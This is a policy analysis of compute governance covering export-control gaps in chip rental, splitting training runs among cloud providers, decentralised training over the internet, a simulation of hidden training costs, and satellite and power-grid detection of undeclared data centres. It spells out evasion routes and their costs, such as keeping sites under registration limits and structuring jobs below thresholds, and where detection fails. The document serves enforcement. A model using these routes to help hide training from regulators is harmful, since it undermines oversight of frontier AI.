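Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). IAPS objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass the legislation on 25 June 2026 (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

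BIS has meanwhile used its existing power over shipments. Under its limit on exports to data centres that serve Chinese-headquartered companies, described earlier, a cloud company's customers matter when it orders new hardware, but the limit does not make renting out that hardware an export.

### Chinese companies' computing abroad

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy the chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located. The requirement dates from November 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) explains. Exporters had reason to be confused, because BIS had moved the requirement into a broader set of rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, and then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce those rules.

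Quartz (2026) reports that the dispute was over whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026), overseas subsidiaries may have obtained hundreds of thousands of chips this way. BIS's guidance lets data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence keep using them until the agency says otherwise, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026).

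Rented chips add to the computing power China gets from these purchased chips. Grunewald calculated that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together provide almost half of China's AI computing power, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone is about a third. If both count China's total in the same way, rented chips provide up to a sixth, or very roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Both estimates are uncertain, and the difference between them is even more uncertain, but it suggests that renting is more than a minor gap in the export controls.

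### Splitting a job among providers

Compute structuring means splitting one large computing job so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Some bank customers do the same with cash, splitting it into smaller amounts because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Investigators call this structuring.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the threshold in California's law, and divides the work equally among four providers. Each part is

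3 × 10^26 / 4 = 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

which is a quarter below the threshold. If the parts run side by side for 90 days at half of peak speed, each provider supplies about 19,500 H100s. The providers could also work one after another, each continuing from the partly trained model. The developer still has to report the run under California's law, which counts the total. Splitting it only means that no single provider's records would contradict a developer who stayed silent.

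Heim and colleagues think a well-chosen threshold would make it difficult to split a training run among providers. If a regulator sets the threshold just above today's largest models, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to use more than ten providers. Few companies have that many chips to rent. But the argument weakens quickly at lower thresholds. A part just under the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 260 H100s for 90 days, which far more companies could supply.

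*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to add up the parts of a split training run. Each provider would first mark a job as possible training if its total computing, its speed or the bandwidth between its servers exceeded a set limit. The suggested limit for total computing is 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the legal threshold. A regulator or the providers would then add up each customer's marked jobs, including those that run one after another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. A total above the legal threshold would trigger an investigation.

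In the example, each part is 75 times the 10^24 FLOP limit for marking a job, and the four together are three times the legal threshold. To keep every part below the marking limit, the developer would need more than 300 parts. Disguising the work would not help much at this stage, because adding fake activity to a training job does not reduce the computing it needs.

The speed limit catches customers who spread their training over a longer period. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train and would be out of date by then. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over three years needs about 10^18 FLOP per second, or 1,070 H100s at peak speed. Each provider in the example rents out 18 times as many chips, so all four jobs would attract attention even if nobody connected them.

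Any company that rents 1,100 H100s to run a chatbot would also trigger an alarm. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few customers can afford to train a frontier model. Many more can afford 1,100 chips, so inspectors could have to check many lawful customers.

### What detection depends on

Someone also has to identify which of the marked jobs are training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training as other work.

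The providers must also share their records with one another or with a central body. Seferis and Fist say this happens only partially today, and consider the obstacle more political and legal than technical. US antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their customers, so Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance. Providers in different countries would also need their governments to agree.

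Shared records help only if they identify each customer consistently. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing company names with anonymous identifiers to protect privacy. If the developer in the example rented through four apparently unrelated companies, the records would show four customers, each below the threshold. That makes the check on beneficial owners important, but banking regulators have had trouble with shell companies for years.

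Seferis and Fist identify one case in which their method would fail even with good records: when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. They considered this unlikely at the frontier. The methods available when they wrote cut communication by a factor of about 500, but researchers had tested them only on small models. Seferis and Fist thought that even this reduction would leave a large, regular flow of data between providers.

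Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less confident, although Egan co-wrote the original customer-identification proposal. They agree that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a split training job, but expect this to be hard unless providers share information. They also doubt that the timing of the traffic will stay recognisable. In one training run over the internet, the sites synchronised only every 38 minutes, and operators can vary the interval. They think work on customer identification and monitoring is progressing too slowly to meet the risk.

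Traffic between sites is also becoming a weaker clue because lawful developers now produce it. Seferis and Fist assume that a training run normally exchanges no data with the outside world, but Kryś and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres.

For a run near 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist are more convincing, because even the parts of such a run are enormous and few companies can host them. However, they describe what providers could detect under a reporting scheme that the United States does not have. The doubts of Kryś and colleagues are more convincing for a threshold as low as 10^24.

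A threshold can also miss evasion that doesn't involve splitting a training run. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring smaller customers partly because a rival country could run its routine computing on foreign clouds and free its own chips for training.

### Computing without an independent provider

The largest developers often own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. When Google trains a model on its own chips, it is both the cloud provider and the customer that the provider is supposed to check. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct government inspections for these companies, and say an AI company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Such inspections would be a separate control, because the cloud scheme depends on the provider having some reason to report truthfully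 on its customer.

Foreign providers are another gap, because a customer turned away in the United States can look for a provider in a country without such rules. American companies would then lose business with no gain in safety. Heim and colleagues suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that impose similar checks. That would give the United States influence over new data centres in Malaysia, but little over Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent when they use Chinese or smuggled chips.

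Some projects pool chips that belong to many private owners. A company that runs a marketplace for them could check its customers as a cloud provider does, if it is in a country that requires such checks. Several start-ups want to remove the central operator, so that the machines admit new members and divide up the work themselves. Kryś and colleagues say that no training system is fully decentralised yet. If one were, a regulator would have no company to send an order to, and a training run could continue after individual owners disconnected their chips.

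These pools can be large. Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. That equals the raw speed of only about 1,000 H100s, and Kryś and colleagues warn that the figure does not translate directly to AI training. A pool of that size would be far too slow for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but at half its raw speed it could complete 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty draft's prohibition begins, in about 23 days.

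## Training thresholds and training spread over many small sites

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud provider to check on it, and could avoid registering the chips by spreading one large training run over many small sites. This was impractical until recently because chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

### Why training normally needs one cluster

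Usually, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model during training. Each group processes a different part of a batch of text and calculates a correction for every parameter. The groups then average their corrections, which keeps the copies identical, and start on the next batch. The chips exchange updates several times per second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

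Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long this would take over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 32 bits per correction, one exchange takes

2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. The two is there because each site has to pass on its own corrections and then the combined result. DeepSeek's training data would need about 235,000 exchanges, so communication alone would take more than 5,000 years.

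Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet. That is roughly a thousand times faster than a good home connection. The usual training method makes every chip wait for the slowest one, so a single failure can stop the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B, or about one every three hours.

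Distance alone does not prevent developers from splitting training between sites. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, at over 96% of the speed it reached at a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. But both examples rely on huge data centres joined by fast links, which a regulator could find about as easily as any other large data centre. Small sites with ordinary connections would be much harder to find.

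### Exchanging updates less often

Sites can send less data by exchanging updates less often. One way to do this is local SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training models. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites average their results. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, adapts this idea to language models.

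Suppose every site starts a round with the same parameters, θ. After H steps, site r has its own version, θ_r. It sends the others the difference,

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

and every site then computes the same new model:

θ_new = θ − α × (average of all the Δ_r)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality with H as high as 500. In Epoch AI's example, an H of 500 would cut the communication time from 5,000 years to about ten.

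Compressing the updates saves more. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72.7-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. Each site divided its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. A block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each site added what it had not sent to its next update, so that small corrections would accumulate until they were large enough to send. The same compression would cut the ten years in the example to about 25 days, although nobody has shown that a model of that size would still train well with both savings at their maximum.

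Later versions of DiLoCo also reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the update in parts while training continues, much as DeepSeek hid the delay of its slower chips. In Decoupled DiLoCo, sites do not have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the necessary bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

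These methods have two main drawbacks. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient as the number of copies grows. Training with eight copies instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing to get the same result, according to Epoch AI. Each site also needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

Pipeline parallelism avoids the memory problem by giving each site only some of the model's layers. The sites must then exchange intermediate results for every batch, which takes far more communication unless they can compress those results too.

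### The largest runs so far

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s in all |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Sites run by approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 sites at a time, mostly with 8 B200s each |
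| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | About 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 A100s in five data centres |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | About 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 sites, mostly with consumer chips |

The approximate training compute figures come from the rule C = 6ND. None of these runs reached 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty draft's ban begins. Covenant-72B came closest, at about half that amount.

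INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 8.3 minutes. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but each exchange took only 70 seconds after 20 minutes of training, so its chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

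The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds reported by Lidin and colleagues, at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72.7 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, a site would need nearly two and a half minutes to upload its update and ten minutes to download 19 others. The sites may have had faster connections than the stated limits, or the limits may apply to each chip. Even a 12-minute exchange would be shorter than the 20 minutes of training, so a streaming method could hide most of the delay. Still, Covenant-72B is weaker evidence for training over home connections than its 94.5% suggests.

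Covenant-72B is about as good as Meta's Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama, but did slightly worse on several other tests. But Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark judged in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

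Covenant-72B's sites were also larger than the treaty draft allows without registration, since eight B200s equal about 18 H100s and the limit is 16. Pluralis-8B used very small sites, many with a single consumer chip. Its developer, Pluralis, divided the model into seven stages and gave each site only one. Avraham and colleagues report that participants joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, yet the run kept 63% of the efficiency of a comparable H100 cluster. At the same rate, it would have needed more than four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

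Some later projects have more parameters than Covenant-72B but much less training. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a 100-billion-parameter model split into 16 stages, with one A100 per stage and three copies of the whole model. It trained about 65% as fast as it would have in one data centre, but the developers stopped it after about two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, it would have needed more than three years to process a trillion tokens. The run shows that the system works at this size, but not that it produces a good model.

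Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a May 2026 demonstration of a 176-billion-parameter model across four internet-connected sites, but does not say how much training was done. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that the network that produced Covenant-72B announced a trillion-parameter run in April. The model the network has released since, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has 10 billion parameters.

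Epoch AI found that the largest internet-based training runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. In December 2025, the internet-based runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

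Most of these projects depend on volunteers or small investors, and the open ones also have to check whether strangers are doing the work honestly. A large company hiding from a regulator could buy its own chips and trust all its sites. Volunteer networks may therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power such a company could assemble.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, a colleague of Scher's at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a hidden run by such a company would cost. In the simulation, each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents, the limit above which the treaty draft requires registration. The sites have home-grade internet connections, with 100 megabits per second of bandwidth and a 100-millisecond delay. Each run can last up to 740 days.

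The time limit comes from a model of when a long training run stops being worthwhile. If chips, software and budgets are improving quickly, a competitor can start later and still finish with a better model. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware, software and investment. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow this growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, which gives about two years.

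The simulator then reduces the raw computing in two steps:

useful compute = raw compute × η

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × χ

The factor η (eta) covers the losses from spreading the work over many sites, and is itself a product of up to four factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | Source of the loss | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart during the H steps between exchanges | About 0.90 to 0.98 |
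| η_comp | Compression makes each update less accurate | 0.99 |
| η_rep | Averaging many copies trained on different data gives a poorer result than training one | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Sites that share one copy have to compress their intermediate results | 1 if each site holds a whole copy; lower otherwise |

The number of copies usually matters most. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies go down parallel valleys, the average of their positions may be on the hill between them.

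The factor χ (chi) is a penalty for a model whose size is poorly matched to its amount of training data. For any amount of computing, one combination of the two gives the best result, and the simulator's figures imply a ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter. Small sites lack the memory for a large model, so the company has to train a small model on far more tokens per parameter, with diminishing returns.

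In the 34-site run in the table below, the chips perform about 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP. With η at 0.37 and χ at 0.625, the result is

2.75 × 10^25 × 0.37 × 0.625 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24

so the company gets a model that it could have trained in one ordinary cluster with less than a quarter of the computing.

| Useful compute | Sites | Model size | η | χ | Equivalent ordinary training | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
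| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 91 billion | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 160 billion | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | 250 billion | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 180 billion | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $3.8 billion |

Three of these targets match the thresholds in the treaty draft, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Increasing useful compute tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, takes about 140 times as many sites. In the smaller runs, a site with 16 chips performs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. In the largest run, it performs only about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, presumably because pairs of sites share each copy of the model and spend most of their time waiting for data from each other.

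Slowing connections from 30 to 10 megabits per second would raise the hardware cost of 10^25 FLOP of useful compute from about $119 million to $2.8 billion. But Rahman rejects bandwidth limits as a control because they would have to keep everyone's internet connection far below today's normal speeds.

### Passing a threshold without matching the frontier

The $3.8 billion run gives the company a model equivalent to one trained in the ordinary way with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-4, a 2023 model. GPT-5 used about three times as much. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models" is therefore hard to defend using the simulator's own results.

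The χ penalty may be somewhat too harsh. Developers often train a smaller model on more than the ideal amount of text because smaller models are cheaper to run. But the largest simulated run uses 51 times the ideal amount, far more than those savings could justify.

Training after the first stage is easier to spread over many sites, so it might close some of the gap. Prime Intellect used more than 800 sites to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model, INTELLECT-2, seemed to do worse than the original. They could not tell whether the distributed training was the cause.

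Breaking a law that counts FLOP can cost much less than Rahman's figures suggest, because the law's count includes wasted FLOP, while the simulator's targets are for useful compute, after the losses in η. At about 8 × 10^23 raw FLOP per site, 13 sites like those in the 34-site run would pass the EU's threshold, for about $12 million. About 125 would pass California's, for roughly $113 million instead of $3.8 billion. The model would be much worse, but the developer would still have broken the law if it reported nothing.

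The European and Californian figures also combine rules from different places. Neither law has a hardware threshold for registration, so a developer hiding a run from those regulators could use one ordinary data centre. Rahman estimates that this would cut the cost of 10^25 FLOP to about a third. The simulation is therefore more useful for judging the treaty draft, or a future law with a similar registration rule, than the two laws in force.

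### How far the simulation can be trusted

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 model copies. By Rahman's count, the simulator extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The models in the published results have at most 310 billion parameters, about 20 times the largest in the experiments, so extrapolating the number of copies is the bigger problem.

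The estimate for 10^24 FLOP hardly depends on this extrapolation. It needs only two copies of a 91-billion-parameter model, and Covenant-72B, a model nearly that large, has already been trained using up to 20 copies. One unregistered site could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years with 8-bit arithmetic, so two could exceed the treaty draft's limit. The finding that someone could do this with $1.6 million of hardware is well supported.

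The estimate for 10^25 FLOP is plausible but less certain, because it assumes 34 copies of a model twice the size of Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency falls 1.5-fold with every eightfold increase in copies, which would give an efficiency of about 0.5 for 34 copies. Rahman's overall η of 0.37 is more cautious, but both estimates rely on the same experiments with small numbers of copies.

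Nobody has tested anything like the largest run, which needs more than 2,300 copies, each shared between two sites. Under conservative assumptions about compressing intermediate results, splitting each copy over eight sites would lower η_act to 0.56. With 2,000 sites, the quality-adjusted compute would then be roughly half of Rahman's best guess. The formula for χ is also uncertain at this scale, and the error could go in either direction.

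The largest run would also need a huge amount of text. Rahman assumes that the company never has to reuse data, and says this would take tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have gathered from the open web. The total is even higher using the simulator's figures, where raw compute of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP on a 180-billion-parameter model works out to about 235 trillion tokens, or 15 times Llama's training set. A company with less data would have to repeat it, and the model would be worse than the simulator predicts.

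Keeping a training run secret for two years would be hard, but a shorter run needs more hardware. To do the same computing in six months, the company would need at least four times as many sites, and the extra copies would lower η further. Rahman argues that this affects the quality of the model more than whether the company can train it. That is reasonable for the treaty draft's low threshold, where the company would go from two sites to perhaps eight or ten, but less convincing at 10^26 FLOP.

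The simulator also assumes that every site finishes its work on time. At Meta's rate of one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, the largest run, with 75,000 chips, would be interrupted about every 40 minutes. Software can let the other sites keep training, but a company would still need a large staff to install and maintain the machines at 4,706 sites, and any of those people could report it.

Rahman expects that investigators would easily notice private companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on chips in a market economy. The smuggling cases give reason to doubt this. The largest run needs about a sixth as many chips as Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips before Nvidia stopped supplying it, and investigators noticed only after it had received the hardware. The 34-site run needs 544 chips, less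 than a quarter of the 2,400 that one smuggler reportedly handled in a single order.

### A memory limit for unregistered sites

The version of the treaty draft that Rahman analysed measures a site only by its computing speed, which favours older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s have slightly less computing speed than 16 H100s, so their owner would not have to register them, but they have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s. Training in the simulation takes about 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the A100s can hold a model of about 250 billion parameters, while the H100s can hold only about 91 billion.

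Rahman therefore proposes requiring owners to register any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, even if it is below the speed limit. A company that wanted to stay hidden would have to train a smaller model, which lowers χ, or divide a larger one among several sites, which lowers η. Rahman estimates that the company would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more.

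An extra 50% would raise the price from $31 million to about $46 million, which is unlikely to stop a company already willing to break the law. The additional sites matter more because each one needs a building, equipment and staff, and gives investigators another chance to discover the operation.

The limit would make no difference to the cheapest run above 10^24 FLOP. Each of that run's two sites has 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so both would already comply. So would the 4,706 sites in the $3.8 billion run. The proposal would make evasion more expensive in the middle of the range, but it would not affect the cheapest way around the ban it is meant to protect. To close that gap, a treaty would need a lower cap on computing speed per site or a way to track chips even in small groups.

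Rahman expects the memory limit to place little burden on lawful users, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B200s has about 1,536 gigabytes, so its owner would have to register it. The existing speed limit would already cover that server, but a fixed memory limit will apply to more ordinary machines as chips improve.

Better pipeline methods could also weaken the memory limit. Each site in the Orion-100B run had one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a sixteenth of the proposed limit, yet 16 sites together held a full copy of a 100-billion-parameter model. Cruz describes the method that compressed the sites' intermediate results 64-fold as lossless, while Rahman assumes that such compression reduces quality. Orion-100B trained too briefly to show who is right. If a full-length run shows little loss, companies will be able to train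 large models on sites with very little memory, and the limit will lose most of its effect.

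## Finding undeclared data centres from outside

The treaty draft relies on owners to register any group of chips above its limits, so enforcing it also requires a way to find unregistered groups. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed looking for them in satellite images and energy records. Epoch AI has since applied similar methods to large sites, most of which nobody is trying to hide.

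### What a large site shows

A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that much of its cooling equipment has to be outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a factory or warehouse: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Most of these features are visible in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on some chillers are visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres.

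The cooling equipment also indicates how large the site is. Epoch AI's researchers used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and fans. They then calculate

IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units / overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects four out of five of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

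Satellite images taken over months show when a site is under construction and when it starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, where land clearing began in October 2023. The analysts inferred from coloured streaks, which spinning fans leave in satellite images, that the first building was running by June 2025. They later used cars parked outside and water vapour above the cooling towers as further signs of activity.

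Documents fill some of the gaps. Backup generators usually run on diesel, so American data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the number of generators and their capacity. But a site can have more equipment than its permits cover. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permits for 15. Company announcements are less reliable than permits. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but FAS found that an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

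### From 100,000 chips to 16

Electricity use shows most simply why size matters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives figures that lead to this rule for a group of n H100s:

P = n × 1.28 kW × 0.8 × 1.6

The 1.28 kilowatts (kW) is each chip's share of its server's rated power. Servers typically use about 80% of that rating, and cooling adds about 60% to what they use. For 100,000 chips, the rule gives 164 megawatts (MW), as much as 135,000 average American homes use. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the requirement at 150 to 200 MW. Sixteen chips need only 26 kW, as much as about 20 homes.

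Newer chips use more power each, but less for the same amount of computing. By the same rule, 100,000 B200s need about 230 MW and provide as much computing as 225,000 H100s. Eight B200s are slightly faster than 16 H100s and need only 18 kW.

The local power lines that leave a substation carry roughly 6 MW each. The 100,000 H100s would need about 27 of these lines, so in practice they would need their own high-voltage connection or power plant. The 16 chips would add less than half a percent to the load on one line.

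### What the public catalogue covers

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. In late November, Epoch AI's catalogue listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. By 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

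The two percentages are shares of different totals. An Epoch AI newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million. The "20.2 million chips" are therefore probably H100-equivalents, and the 15% would have been about 19% of the hardware in operation. Even measured from 19%, coverage has more than doubled.

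Tracing 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to their owners was feasible because five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The traced total is already out of date, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would have more than doubled the world's stock during 2026.

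A chip outside the catalogue is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI mostly lists large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage is best in the United States. Some of the missing chips are in older or smaller data centres that nobody has tried to conceal. Others have been sold but not yet installed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates count a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

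Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit could be too low, because chips with a known buyer can also be hidden. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out smuggled chips, so some of the 660,000 H100-equivalents it thinks smugglers took there may still be listed under another owner.

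### Lookalikes and missed sites

Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to them, yet a single site can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI also warns that the many sites below 100 MW it has not catalogued could add up to a lot of computing.

Its researchers have also overestimated capacity. They mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the error because no building of that size could use so much power, but a smaller overestimate might have gone unnoticed.

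Ordinary data centres also have generators, substations and cooling units. At Horinger the analysts could tell the two kinds apart because one of the three zones lacked the cooling capacity that AI chips need. Cryptocurrency mines are harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A mine that size uses about as much electricity as 46,000 H100s and, like an AI data centre, runs day and night.

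Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips in a building. FAS accepts that nobody can see the chips, but argues that the images can be used to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. It considers them poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or an existing database, and then looks for the site. The operator of a secret data centre would try not to leave any of those leads, so Epoch AI's 46% is a poor guide to how many secret sites it would find.

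### Why small sites are harder to find

*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: monitoring the chips in declared buildings, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the first two stay feasible as the size limit falls, because inspectors can monitor each declared chip individually and only a few factories make new ones. Finding hidden chips gets harder, because a smaller site has fewer distinctive features and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

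| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous load | Cooling visible from outside | Sites with a similar or larger load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus smelters, paper mills and crypto mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores |
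| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus a large number of mid-size businesses |
| 16 | About 26 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States alone |

The last row relies on Parshall's figures, which include cooling. The first three use Koopmanschap and Barten's simpler figure of 1 kW per chip.

The 10,000-chip site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling tower makes it conspicuous because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have one. A 100-chip site is harder to spot because it fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

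Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection from outside fails below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly on the basis of one test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test was easier than an inspector's task, because someone had already chosen which images to analyse.

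Even if the size below which satellites fail to detect data centres were ten times lower, it would still be far above the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on the largest data centres, but not the limit in the treaty draft.

### Small sites in electricity records

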